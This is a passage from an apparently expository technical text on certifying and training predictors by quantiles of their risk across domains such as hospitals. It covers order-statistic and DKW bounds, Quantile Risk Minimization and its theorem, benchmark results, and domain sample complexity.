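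m ≈ (x/4)(1 + α)/(1 − α) + k/2,

where x is the (1−δ)-quantile of a chi-square distribution with 2(k+1) degrees of freedom. For two failures, α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, x is 12.59 and the formula gives 60.8. The exact answer is 61.

These are the smallest studies that can lead to a certificate, and a good classifier may well fail them. A classifier that exceeds the threshold in 5% of hospitals meets the 90% requirement, but it has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 hospitals without a failure (0.95^29). With 61 hospitals and two failures allowed, its chance of passing is 41%. A ministry that wants to be fairly sure of approving such a classifier needs an even larger study.

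The investigators must also choose the threshold or rank before they see the results. If they look at all 30 error rates and then pick whichever statement sounds best, they have 30 chances to be wrong, each with a probability of up to 5%.

### A band that covers every threshold

Sometimes nobody can fix the threshold in advance, because different hospitals tolerate different error rates. The investigators then need a bound that holds at every threshold simultaneously. Write F(t) for the true fraction of domains with a risk of at most t, and F̂(t) for the same fraction among the m observed domains. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the largest gap between the two curves:

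Pr_S{ |F̂(t) − F(t)| > ε for some t } ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Its three namesakes proved it in 1956 with an unspecified constant in place of the 2, and Massart showed in 1990 that 2 is enough. A certificate needs protection only against F being lower than F̂. For that purpose the factor 2 can go (as long as δ is at most one half), and with confidence 1−δ

F(t) ≥ F̂(t) − √(log(1/δ)/(2m)) for every t.

For 30 hospitals and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.223. At t = 0.24, where F̂ is 1, the band certifies 77.7% of hospitals, compared with 90.5% from the maximum alone. At t = 0.2, it certifies 71%, compared with 80.5%. In return, every hospital can look up the error rate it can tolerate, such as 0.15, after the study.

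The DKW band is most conservative at high levels, which matter most for safety. Its width is the same at every threshold t, but the standard deviation of F̂(t) is √(F(1−F)/m), which for m = 30 falls from 0.091 at F = 0.5 to 0.040 at F = 0.95. For the median, the band does nearly as well as a bound designed for the median alone. Its threshold is the 22nd of the 30 ordered risks, compared with the 20th for the single-purpose bound. At high levels α, the number of domains the band requires grows as 1/(1−α)², compared with 1/(1−α) for a bound designed for a single level. The table shows how many domains each method needs at 95% confidence.

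| Level α | Maximum (no failures) | Exact binomial, two failures | One-sided DKW, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 | 61 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 124 | 600 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 628 | 14,979 |

A band built from the ranks can be narrower at the top. One could compute a separate bound for each of the 30 ordered risks, each with an error probability of 0.05/30. All 30 bounds then hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, and the maximum certifies 80.8% of hospitals, more than DKW does. This is still too cautious, because the 30 bounds tend to fail in the same studies. The Berk–Jones method computes the largest common error probability that keeps the overall confidence at 95%.

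*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) uses such bands to bound quantiles, superquantiles and related measures of a predictor's loss. It also introduces a truncated band that ignores the low ranks, which leaves more of the permitted error for the upper tail. In an object-detection task, the upper bound on a chosen quantile of the loss was 0.166 from a single order statistic, 0.179 from Berk–Jones and 0.287 from DKW, while the actual value was between 0.13 and 0.15. For the 0.9-superquantile, which was actually about 0.21, the truncated band gave a bound of 0.419 and a constant-width band gave 0.971, close to the maximum possible loss of 1. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) reports that the approach still tends to overestimate risk.

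The losses in these experiments are those of individual examples from one distribution. The method only requires independent draws from one distribution, so it also works when the m numbers are the risks of m domains sampled that way. Applying it to the losses of all 15,000 patients would be a mistake, because patients at the same hospital are not independent of each other. With 0–1 loss it would also be pointless, since every quantile would be either 0 or 1.

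### Measured error rates in place of true ones

If a predictor's true error rate at a hospital is 0.27, there is about a 7% chance that its measured rate on 500 patients will be 0.24 or less. The highest measured rate across hospitals may therefore be below the highest true rate, and a certificate has to allow for this.

Najafi, Sani and Farnia (2025), in *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts*, prove a bound that covers both layers of sampling. They have in mind a company that tries out a model on some of its users before releasing it to the rest. Each user's device reports only its average loss, so no private data leave it. Most of the paper concerns a release to a different population of users, but one theorem assumes the same population. For any loss between 0 and 1, it states that with confidence 1−δ, for every t at once,

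Pr_D[R(f, D) ≥ t] ≤ (fraction of observed domains with R̂_i ≥ t − a_i) + b,

a_i = √(log((m+1)/δ)/(2n_i)), b = √(log(2(m+1)/δ)/(2m)),

where R̂_i is the measured risk in the i-th domain and n_i is the number of examples there.

The correction a_i lowers the average loss above which a domain counts as a failure, because the sample may understate the domain's risk. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, by which an average of n losses between 0 and 1 falls below its expected value by more than a with probability at most exp(−2na²). The correction b comes from the DKW inequality and accounts for the possibility that the sampled domains are easier than usual. The proof covers m+1 possible errors, which are a misleading sample in each of the m domains and a misleading set of domains. Each has probability at most δ/(m+1), so the probability that any of them occurs is at most δ.

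| Domains m | Examples per domain n | Correction to the threshold (a) | Correction to the level (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 500 | 0.080 | 0.345 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.068 | 0.100 |

No hospital in the example had a measured error rate above 0.24, so for a threshold just above 0.32 the counted fraction is zero and the bound equals b. The theorem therefore certifies that at least about 65% of hospitals have a true error rate of at most roughly 0.32. Testing ten times as many patients at each hospital would reduce a from 0.080 to 0.025 but leave b at 0.345, because b depends only on the number of hospitals.

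Some of this loss comes from how the proof divides δ. Only one part in 31 goes to the draw of hospitals, which is by far the larger source of uncertainty. If half of δ went to a one-sided DKW bound for this draw and the other half were split among the 30 hospitals, the correction to the level would fall to 0.248, and the correction to the threshold would rise only to 0.084.

Investigators who need only one threshold can get a much better bound by applying the order-statistic argument directly to the measured rates. If every hospital tests the classifier on 500 patients, the measured rates are independent draws from one distribution, so with 95% confidence, at most 9.5% of all hospitals would measure a rate above 0.24 in such a test. A hospital with a true rate above 0.28 would measure more than 0.24 with a probability of about 0.97 or higher. If a fraction p of hospitals have true rates above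 0.28, at least 0.97p would measure more than 0.24, so p is at most 0.095/0.97, or 9.8%.

At least 90% of hospitals therefore have a true error rate of at most 0.28. If the hospitals had known their true rates, the threshold would have been 0.24 at almost the same level, so having only 500 patients at each hospital raises it by about 0.04. This shortcut relies on equal sample sizes and 0–1 loss, for which the binomial distribution gives the 0.97. Najafi and colleagues' theorem handles unequal sample sizes and other bounded losses, and it holds for all thresholds simultaneously.

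They tested their bound on a simulated network of 1,000 clients with 1,000 images each, using four public image datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN, EMNIST and ImageNet). They treated 500 clients as observed and the other 500 as unseen, although an appendix gives the numbers as 100 and 400. The bound held for the whole population in every case they plotted. With 500 observed clients, b is 0.100, so even a model that did well on all of them could be certified for at most 90% of clients. With 100 observed clients, b would be about 0.20.

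The researchers created synthetic clients by applying a different random distortion to each client's images, giving each client a random mix of image classes, or both. This made every client an independent draw from the same population. The experiment confirms that the bound is easy to compute and works when its assumptions are true, but it provides no evidence that real phones or hospitals satisfy those assumptions.

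### The highest level that m domains can certify

The maximum of 30 risks certifies 90.5% of hospitals, and no other use of the same 30 numbers can reliably certify more. Comparing two populations of hospitals shows why. In the first, every hospital has an error rate of at most 0.24. The second is identical except that slightly more than a fraction 1−α of its hospitals have an error rate of 1.

A sample of m hospitals from the second population contains no failing hospitals with probability close to α^m. Such a sample looks just like one from the first population, so a method that would give the first population a threshold below 1 gives the same threshold to the second, where it is false. A method that reliably produces a useful threshold for the first population therefore errs on the second with probability about α^m. Keeping that probability below δ requires α to be no higher than about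 δ^(1/m), which is the level that the maximum achieves.

At 95% confidence this ceiling is close to 1 − 3/m. Lowering the confidence raises it, but m domains still cannot certify a level much above 1 − 1/m with useful confidence. At α = 1 − 1/m, the probability that the sample contains no failing domain is (1 − 1/m)^m, which is 0.36 for m = 30 and approaches 0.37 as m grows. With 30 sampled hospitals, a certificate for 29/30 of hospitals could therefore have at most about 64% confidence, and one for 99% of hospitals at most about 26%.

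*Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* cites a proof by Robbins that tolerance limits, such as this threshold, can be valid for every distribution only if they come from order statistics, which are values picked from the sample by their rank. Pourmohamad and colleagues object that such limits often need large samples, and they offer a more flexible method that often gives shorter intervals in their simulations. They tune it on resamples of the observed data. No resample contains a domain worse than the worst one observed, so the tuning cannot reveal a type of hospital that the study missed.

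Exceeding the ceiling requires an assumption about the unobserved part of the risk distribution, such as the shape of its upper tail. Blatman and colleagues warn against assuming a normal distribution when samples are small, because the assumption matters in the tail, where a small sample has almost no data to check it.

### Why the training domains cannot double as test domains

All these bounds assume that the observed risks are independent draws from the risk distribution of f. If the 30 hospitals also supplied the training data, f depends on them and the bounds no longer follow. The quantile q_α(f) then also depends on the sample, and the probability that the risk in a training domain falls below it can exceed α.

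In an extreme case of this failure, a classifier memorises the records of all 15,000 patients and guesses at random for anyone else. Its measured error rate is 0 at all 30 hospitals. The order-statistic formula would then certify an error rate of 0 in 90.5% of hospitals, although the classifier is useless for new patients in every hospital.

Testing on new patients from the same 30 hospitals would detect the memoriser, but the argument would still fail. A classifier can learn to recognise a hospital, for instance from marks its scanner leaves on images, and apply a rule that works only there. Its true error rates at the training hospitals are then low, but we can infer little from them about its error rate at the 31st. The camera-trap classifier's error rate more than doubled at new locations, so a certificate based on new pictures from the old locations would have been far too optimistic,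 however many pictures the researchers had used.

Training on the test domains in effect turns them into a sample biased towards low risk. McVittie and colleagues show by simulation that tolerance limits can fail badly on another kind of biased sample, a survey of people who already have dementia. Such a survey is more likely to include those who live with the disease longer. They used the Scheffé–Tukey formula to choose sample sizes that should have covered 80% of the population with 95% confidence, but the actual confidence was far lower in almost all their settings. They could correct the formula because they knew how survival time affected the chance of being included. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how much training lowers a classifier's error rate at the hospitals that supplied the data.

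The abstract of Najafi and colleagues' paper could lead readers to make this mistake, since it describes certifying a model with measurements from the network "that trained the model". Their proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each client's losses, which requires a model that does not depend on those losses. The theorem is therefore sound for a model fixed in advance, but it does not cover one fitted to the same clients' data.

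The straightforward remedy is to set some domains aside for testing, but this has drawbacks when there are few of them. If a team trains on 15 of its 30 hospitals and tests on the other 15, the maximum certifies only 82% of hospitals, instead of the 90.5% it would certify if all 30 could be used for testing. The classifier is also trained on half as many hospitals, which may make it worse.

The bound can be adjusted for a milder form of reuse. Suppose the team trains ten classifiers elsewhere, tests them all on the same 30 hospitals, and keeps the one with the lowest maximum. Snell and colleagues account for this choice by dividing δ by the number of candidates, so that all the bounds hold at once, including the one for the chosen classifier. With δ = 0.005 for each classifier, the maximum certifies 83.8% of hospitals. Certifying 90% takes 51 hospitals for ten candidates and 94 for a thousand,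 compared with 29 for one.

The list of candidate predictors must be complete before the tests begin. Suppose a team tests its classifier at 30 hospitals, sees it fail at two, adjusts it and tests it again at the same 30. The team has then used those 30 hospitals for training, even if it never fed their records to the learning algorithm.

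## Choosing a predictor by a quantile of its risk across domains

The certificates above apply to a classifier whose training ended before the tests began. They do not help anyone build a better one. Eastwood and colleagues turn the guarantee into a training objective, which they call Quantile Risk Minimization:

minimise t over f and t, subject to Pr_D[R(f, D) ≤ t] ≥ α.

The user chooses α, and the learner looks for the predictor with the lowest α-quantile risk, q_α(f). At α = 0.5 this means minimising the median risk, which is the same as minimising the mean risk if the two are equal for every predictor.

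One of the paper's artificial problems is simple enough to solve by hand, and it shows what α does. In every domain, a number y equals an input x₁ plus noise of variance 2. A second input x₂ equals y plus further noise, whose variance s differs between domains. In many domains x₂ is the better clue to y, but nobody knows in advance how noisy it will be in a new one. The best predictors have the form (1−b)x₁ + bx₂, and their mean squared error is

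R = 2(1−b)² + b²s.

The risk rises with s, so its α-quantile is the risk at s_α, the α-quantile of s. Setting the derivative of this risk with respect to b to zero gives b = 2/(2 + s_α). The median of s is 1, so training for the median puts a weight of 2/3 on x₂. At a level α where s_α = 4, the weight falls to 1/3. In a domain with s = 1, the more cautious predictor, with weight 1/3, has a risk of 1.0, compared with 0.67 for the predictor with weight 2/3. In a domain with s = 4, their risks are 1.33 and 2.0, respectively.

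Eastwood and colleagues simulated 1,000 such domains with 200,000 examples each. The predictor they trained for a given quantile had the lowest risk at that quantile, as expected. Their quantile estimates were less accurate with fewer domains.

### Estimating the quantile during training

In practice, investigators do not know Q, so the training algorithm, Empirical Quantile Risk Minimization (EQRM), estimates the quantile from the m training domains. It starts with a predictor that has adjustable parameters θ, such as neural network weights, and repeats four steps.

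1. Compute the current predictor's average loss R̂_i in each training domain.
2. Turn these m numbers into a smooth estimate of the risk distribution, F̂(t) = (1/m) Σ Φ((t − R̂_i)/h), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and h is a width called the bandwidth.
3. Find the estimated quantile q̂, the point where F̂(q̂) = α, by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.
4. Move the parameters a little in the direction that lowers q̂ fastest: θ ← θ − η∇q̂, where η sets the size of the step.

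The second step is kernel density estimation, which replaces each observed risk with a small bell curve and averages the curves. The width of each curve, h, is by default (4/(3m))^(1/5) times the standard deviation of the m risks, or about 0.027 for 30 hospitals whose risks have a standard deviation of 0.05. Eastwood and colleagues also tried Silverman's rule, which is similar and worked very well, and the median distance between pairs of risks, which worked poorly.

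Without smoothing, the estimated quantile would be one of the observed risks, and each step would improve the predictor in that one domain only. With smoothing and a fixed h, differentiating F̂(q̂) = α gives

∇q̂ = Σ w_i ∇R̂_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−(q̂ − R̂_i)²/(2h²)).

Each step therefore mainly targets domains whose risk is near the quantile. If q̂ is 0.2, a hospital with an error rate of 0.24 has about a third of the weight of one at 0.2, and a hospital at 0.12 has about 1%. A hospital at 0.4 would have almost no weight, so the learner would gain almost nothing by reducing its error rate. In the actual algorithm, h grows with the spread of the risks, so a hospital whose risk is far from the quantile keeps some influence through its effect on h. The smoothed curve also extends beyond the highest observed risk, which matters when α is close to 1.

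Some separate evidence suggests that smoothing helps. *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* compares kernel estimates of a high quantile with plain sample quantiles in a meta-learning experiment on fitting sine curves. The kernel estimates were more accurate, and their error fell faster as the number of tasks grew.

Large networks train on small batches of data, so the procedure is cruder in practice than in the four-step description. On the camera-trap pictures, Eastwood and colleagues used batches of 32 pictures from eight cameras. Each training step estimated a 0.9-quantile from eight average losses, each over about four pictures, although the training set had 243 cameras. They started from a network they had already trained to minimise the average loss.

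### Why a low quantile on the training domains can mislead

Suppose 1,000 classifiers each exceed an error rate of 0.2 in 20% of hospitals, and that their failures are independent. Each has a 0.12% chance of staying within 0.2 at all 30 sampled hospitals (0.8^30), but the chance that at least one of them does is about 71%. A learner that selects the classifier with the best record will select a lucky one and underestimate its risk quantile.

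Uniform convergence rules this out because it makes the estimates accurate for every predictor in the class at once, including the one the learner selects. Dividing δ by the number of candidates achieves this for a finite list, but a neural network has infinitely many possible parameter settings. Theorists therefore group predictors that behave almost alike and use one representative for each group. The covering number, K, is the smallest number of representatives needed.

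### A bound for every predictor in the class

The main theorem about EQRM, Theorem D.1 in the paper, has this form:

Pr_S{ q_(α−B−ε)(f) ≤ q̂_α(f) + t_n for every f } ≥ 1 − δ₁ − 8K exp(−mε²/64).

Here q̂_α(f) is the estimated quantile that the algorithm minimises. The sum q̂_α(f) + t_n is an upper bound on a true quantile of the risk, but at a lower level than α. With α = 0.9 and B + ε = 0.1, the risk is at most q̂_α(f) + t_n in at least 80% of domains. The theorem lowers the level because a small error in the level can change the quantile greatly. For instance, a predictor with a risk of 0.2 in 90% of domains and 1.0 in the rest has a 0.9-quantile of 0.2 and a 0.91-quantile of 1.0.

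The term t_n bounds the error within domains. With probability at least 1−δ₁, no predictor's true risk in any observed domain exceeds its measured risk by more than t_n, which shrinks as n grows. Eastwood and colleagues take this bound from existing learning theory.

B is the bias from smoothing, the largest amount by which the smoothed curve, averaged over draws of domains, can exceed the true one. If the true distribution functions are smooth with exponent β, B is at most a constant times h^β, so a narrower bandwidth lowers this bound. The last term is the probability that the observed domains are unrepresentative by more than ε for at least one predictor.

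In the proof of the bound, F_f(t) is the true fraction of domains with a risk of at most t, F̂_f(t) is the smoothed estimate computed from the true risks in the observed domains, and F̄_f(t) is the average of F̂_f(t) over all possible draws of m domains. A guarantee fails when F̂_f is well above F_f. The difference F̂_f − F_f equals (F̂_f − F̄_f) + (F̄_f − F_f), and the second term is at most B.

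The first part uses a second, independent draw of m domains. If some predictor's curve on the first draw differs from its average by more than ε, its curve on the second draw is within ε/2 of that average with probability at least 1/2, provided m is large enough for the final bound to be below 1. When it is, the two curves differ by more than ε/2. The probability that some predictor's curve differs from its average by more than ε is therefore at most twice the probability that some predictor's two curves differ by more than ε/2.

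Replacing the predictor with its representative moves each curve by at most ε/16. The representative's two curves still differ by more than ε/4, so at least one is more than ε/8 from its average. For each curve, the DKW inequality bounds this probability by 2 exp(−2m(ε/8)²). The inequality also applies to the smoothed curves, because smoothing cannot widen the largest gap between two curves (in the theorem's terms, the Lipschitz constant is 1). Multiplying by 2 for the imaginary draw, K for the representatives and 2 for the two curves gives 8K exp(−mε²/32), which is smaller than the theorem's bound of 8K exp(−mε²/64).

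Outside these unlucky cases, F_f(t) ≥ F̂_f(t) − B − ε for every predictor and threshold. The curve based on measured risks reaches α at q̂_α(f). True risks exceed measured ones by at most t_n, so the curve based on true risks reaches α at or before q̂_α(f) + t_n. The true fraction of domains with risk at most q̂_α(f) + t_n is therefore at least α − B − ε.

Some inequality signs in the printed proof are reversed, which is harmless because the argument bounds the gap in both directions. The printed definition of K is a more serious problem because it counts the curves needed to approximate every possible estimated risk distribution, whereas the proof needs a list of predictors, each of which approximates its group on every possible set of domains.

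A class of memorising classifiers shows why the difference matters. Suppose each patient's record names the hospital, and there are far more hospitals than anyone could sample. For every short list of hospitals, the class contains a classifier that is always right at those hospitals and always wrong elsewhere. Each classifier's estimated curve depends only on the fraction of observed hospitals that are on its list, so at ε = 0.1 about 80 curves approximate them all. By the printed bound with K = 80, the estimates are accurate once m is large enough. But for any sample of hospitals, the class contains a classifier that makes no errors at those hospitals and has an error rate of 1 at almost all others.

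The theorem holds if K counts predictors, but K may then be enormous. The paper's result for kernel smoothing has the same gap. The paper bounds the number of curves using only the smoothness of the kernel, and concludes that the loss of level shrinks like (log m / m)^(β/(2β+1)) and that EQRM approaches the best quantile risk in the class. Those conclusions also require a limit on how differently the predictors can behave from one domain to another, which later work on the "domain shattering dimension" measures.

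### How many domains the bound requires

Even for a single predictor (K = 1), the bound is far too loose for real datasets. With the 243 training cameras and ε = 0.1, the last term is 8 exp(−0.038), or about 7.7. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information in this case. Reducing the term to 0.05 requires about 32,500 domains, or about 16,200 with the sharper exponent from the proof. Halving ε to 0.05 raises the theorem's requirement to about 130,000 domains.

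Most of this comes from loose constants. When the representatives are predictors, we can apply the DKW inequality directly to each one, without the imaginary second draw. This gives a bound of 2K exp(−2m(7ε/8)²). For ε = 0.1, the bound falls to 0.05 at 241 domains when K = 1 and at 692 domains when K = 1,000.

The size of the class is the harder problem. The camera-trap experiments used ResNet-50, which has roughly 25 million weights. Under standard counts, log K grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, so the guarantee would require more than a billion domains here. These counts may greatly overstate how many different behaviours training can produce, but that possibility doesn't justify assuming that K is small.

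Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is tight only with many domains. With few domains, they write, α still controls how cautious the predictor is, but α has a less precise interpretation. The theorem therefore gives no usable guarantee for their trained networks, and the support for the method comes from its results in new domains.

### The experiments of 2022

The camera-trap pictures come from the iWildCam dataset and show 182 kinds of animal. The table gives the risks that Eastwood and colleagues measured on the 48 test cameras.

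| Training | Mean | Median | 0.75-quantile | 0.9-quantile | 0.99-quantile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.25 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, α = 0.25 | 2.03 | 2.70 | 3.01 | 3.48 | 5.03 | 5.26 |
| EQRM, α = 0.5 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, α = 0.75 | 1.05 | 0.68 | 1.50 | 2.35 | 4.88 | 5.45 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
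| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Training for the 0.9-quantile of risk lowered that quantile by a third, from 2.73 to 1.81. As the theory predicts, training at 0.9 gave the lowest 0.9-quantile, and training at 0.99 gave the lowest 0.99-quantile. This pattern did not hold at lower levels, where the predictor trained at 0.9 had the lowest median and 0.75-quantile, ahead of the predictors trained for those levels.

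It also had a lower mean than ordinary training, even though ordinary training aims for a low average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be an unrepresentative sample, and that the test cameras may not be drawn from Q at all, since test domains in this collection tend to be harder. The difference may also arise because ordinary training averages over pictures, which favours the cameras that take the most, whereas the table weights every camera equally. Whatever the reason, some of the improvement may have little to do with quantiles.

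The differences are also uncertain. If the 48 cameras are independent draws, the true 0.9-quantile lies between the tenth-highest and the highest measured values with about 97% confidence. For EQRM at α = 0.9, that range starts between 1.26 and 1.81 and ends at 4.48. For ordinary training, it starts between 2.25 and 2.73 and ends at 5.25. The ranges overlap, but the comparison is more reliable than the overlap suggests because both predictors were tested on the same cameras. The table does not show how much the results vary between training runs.

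Under the same assumption, the 48 test cameras provide a guarantee that the theorem could not. None of them was used in training, so the order-statistic argument applies. With 95% confidence, the predictor trained at 0.9 would have a measured risk of at most 4.48 on at least 94% of cameras. The argument is valid for any training method, so researchers can use EQRM as a heuristic and get the guarantee from held-out domains.

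The second large dataset, OGB-MolPCBA, asks for properties of molecules, and each domain is a group of molecules with the same structural core. There are 44,930 domains for training and 43,793 for testing. EQRM at α = 0.99 lowered the highest test risk from 16.04 to 7.16. It lowered the 0.9-quantile only from 0.13 to 0.11, and the mean was slightly higher, at 0.053 against 0.051. (Only the comparison with ordinary training is usable, because the quantiles printed for two rival methods are identical to those in the iWildCam table.)

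The domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the highest risk may reflect one or two unusual molecules instead of a group on which the predictor is reliably bad. Small domains also undermine the theorem's guarantee. With this many domains, the exponential term is acceptable if K is at most 7, but t_n is not, because Hoeffding's inequality gives a value above 1 even for one predictor and a loss between 0 and 1.

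DomainBed is a collection of smaller image datasets with four or six domains each. Experimenters train on all but one domain, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each domain. Average accuracy over five datasets was 63.3% for ordinary training, 64.1% for EQRM and 64.6% for CORAL, an older method that aligns simple statistics of a network's features across domains. About two fifths of EQRM's advantage over ordinary training came from one dataset, a version of the camera-trap pictures, where ordinary training's accuracy had a standard error of 1.8 points. When the experimenters tuned each method on data from the test domain, EQRM's advantage shrank to 0.1 points.

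These datasets provide little evidence about quantiles. Three training domains are too few to estimate a 0.9-quantile, since we can be 95% confident only that the highest of three independent risks is an upper bound for at least 37% of domains. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the bandwidth rule. The experimenters also tuned α as a hyperparameter, drawing it at random between 0.5 and 0.99, so it no longer reflected a chosen tolerance for failure.

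### Evaluating predictors by quantiles

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created DomainBed, found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well on average as methods designed for new domains. Eastwood and colleagues responded that averages had probably hidden real progress, and they want researchers to report the quantiles of a predictor's risk over test domains along with the average.

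Their results support the proposal more strongly than they support this explanation. The molecular dataset shows that two predictors with nearly equal averages can differ greatly in their worst results. On iWildCam, however, the average improved as well, so reporting only the average would still have shown an improvement. DomainBed itself has too few domains to compare quantiles, as they acknowledge, so nobody can check there whether the older methods had better tails.

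Quantile evaluation therefore needs benchmarks with many test domains. The 48 cameras are enough to bound the 0.9-quantile with 95% confidence, but far too few for the 0.99-quantile.

It also needs enough examples in each domain. Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of 0.1 in every domain, and each domain supplies four test examples. The measured rate will be 0 in about 66% of domains, 0.25 in 29% and higher in the rest. The measured 0.9-quantile is then 0.25, although the true one is 0.1. When domains have very few examples, the quantile reflects sampling noise within domains as well as differences between them, and a method can improve it by making fewer large errors on single examples.

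When a benchmark has only a few domains, publishing the result for each one is more informative than any quantile. *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis* (2024) reports each domain's result for several methods of deciding whether a text is favourable. Over four domains, EQRM had a higher average score than a method that minimises the worst training domain's loss (89.90 compared with 89.56), but its lowest score was worse (88.55 compared with 89.20). With four domains, either difference could be chance.

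### Later work on the method

Other researchers have mostly treated EQRM as one baseline among many. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) also uses distributions of risk, but it takes a separate distribution of losses for each training domain and trains the predictor to make these distributions alike. It reports better results than leading methods. Robey's dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), reprints the 2022 study with the same tables, so it adds no new test.

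Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, instead propose minimising the average risk in the training domains, while requiring that the average risk in the test domains has only a small probability of differing from it by ε or more. In their analysis, the training domains may depend on one another but must be independent of the test domains. They also start from the expectation that a trained predictor has lower risk in its training domains than elsewhere, which is a reason to distrust the quantile that EQRM computes from the training domains.

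Their guarantee is marginal, and it is weak when risk varies across domains. One term in the bound is the average distance between a domain's risk and the overall mean, divided by ε. If error rates across hospitals are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.05, that distance is about 0.04. At ε = 0.1 this term alone is about 0.4, and sampling more hospitals does not reduce it.

Dong and colleagues did not include EQRM in their experiments, but both papers report the same results for ordinary training on five DomainBed datasets. With tuning on the test domain, average accuracy across these datasets is 65.7% for their method, 65.1% for EQRM and 65.0% for ordinary training. Like the sentiment study, this compares averages over a few domains, so it does not show whether EQRM achieves its purpose of lowering the 0.9-quantile of risk in a large new sample of domains.

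## How many domains a learner must see

The bound for EQRM requires tens of thousands of domains even for a single predictor. A learner needs far fewer if it fixes a finite list of candidates and a threshold t in advance, then picks any predictor whose risk is at most t in every observed domain. Suppose a team writes down N predictors before seeing any data from m hospitals and, for now, that it can find out each predictor's true risk at each hospital.

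Call a predictor bad if its risk exceeds t in more than a fraction 1−α of all domains. A bad predictor stays within t in one random domain with probability below α, so it stays within t in all m domains with probability below α^m. The rule can go wrong only if at least one bad predictor passes everywhere. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

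Pr_S{ some bad predictor passes in all m domains } ≤ N α^m.

The probability that the guarantee fails is at most δ when the number of domains m is at least log(N/δ) / log(1/α), where N is the number of predictors. For α = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this requires 94 domains for 1,000 predictors and 29 for one. Each tenfold increase in the number of predictors adds about 22 domains, so a million predictors need 160. With only 30 hospitals, the guarantee covers 71.9% of hospitals for a predictor chosen from 1,000, compared with 90.5% for a single predictor.

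Ordinary learning theory uses the same calculation for examples instead of domains. The lecture notes *The PAC Model* give the number of labelled examples needed to choose from a finite class H as a constant times (1/ε) log(|H|/δ), where ε is the permitted error rate. For domains, each hospital counts as one example, the predictor is correct on that example if its risk there is at most t, and 1−α replaces ε.

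Choosing from 1,000 candidates therefore requires 65 extra hospitals. A team with 94 hospitals could also choose a predictor in any way it likes using 65 of them and test it on the other 29. If the predictor passes at all 29, it has the same guarantee, even when the list of candidates is infinite. But the team learns only afterwards whether its predictor passes. A theory of how many domains a learner needs should let the team work out beforehand whether it has enough hospitals to find a good predictor.

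### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Most classes of predictors are infinite, so a union bound over predictors gives no guarantee. For example, a rule might call a patient ill if a blood marker exceeds some cut-off. There are infinitely many cut-offs, but on 500 patients with different marker values they produce only 501 different sets of answers. The union bound only has to cover these sets of answers.

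The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how fast the number of ways a class of predictors can label a set of inputs grows with the size of the set. It is the largest number of inputs that the predictors in the class can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules have VC dimension 1 because they can give either answer for a single patient, but no cut-off labels the patient with the lower marker ill and the one with the higher marker healthy. Linear classifiers with p features have VC dimension p + 1. A class with VC dimension V can label N inputs in at most (eN/V)^V ways (for N ≥ V), which is far fewer than the 2^N possible ways once N is large. A class is learnable from examples in a single domain exactly when V is finite.

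Dwork and colleagues asked the corresponding question about domains in 2025. Their "domain sample complexity" is the smallest number of domains with which some learner can meet the guarantee for given values of t, α and δ. It depends on the domains as well as the predictors. For instance, the predictors in a class may differ widely on inputs that no hospital produces, but those differences don't increase the number of domains needed.

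### Training for the worst observed domain

The 2025 analysis assumes that the class contains a predictor f* with a risk of at most t − g in essentially every domain, where g is a positive margin. f* need not be the best predictor for any particular hospital. For example, its error rate might be 0.25 everywhere, while one hospital has its own classifier with an error rate of 0.01.

This is the only assumption the analysis makes about how the domains are related, but it can fail. If two hospitals have the same kinds of records but one gives each record the opposite diagnosis from the other, any predictor's error rates at the two hospitals add up to 1, so they can't both be below 0.5.

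The learner picks the predictor whose highest measured risk is lowest:

f̂ = the f that minimises max R̂(f, D_i), over the observed domains i = 1, …, m.

This min-max rule is the worst-group objective from the first section, with hospitals as the groups. The analysis assumes that every measured risk is within ε of the true risk, for all predictors and all observed domains. Guaranteeing this with confidence 1−δ takes on the order of (V + log(m/δ))/ε² labelled examples per domain.

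For example, let t = 0.3, g = 0.05 and ε = 0.02, and suppose f* has a true risk of at most 0.21 everywhere. Its measured risks are then below 0.23. The highest measured risk of f̂ cannot be larger than that of f*, so it is also below 0.23. The true risk of f̂ is therefore below 0.25 at every observed hospital, which is more than g below the threshold t.

Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss over the pooled data, can fail here, as Dwork and colleagues illustrate with the even and uneven predictors compared earlier. The uneven predictor has the lower average risk, but at t = 0.3 it fails in half of the domains. It has the lower pooled error in about 82% of samples of 30 equally sized hospitals, and in more than 99.9% of samples of 300. Adding domains therefore makes pooling more likely to select the wrong predictor. With 30 hospitals, the min-max rule selects the even predictor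 unless all of them come from the half of domains where the uneven one makes no errors, which has a probability of about one in a billion.

### The domain shattering dimension

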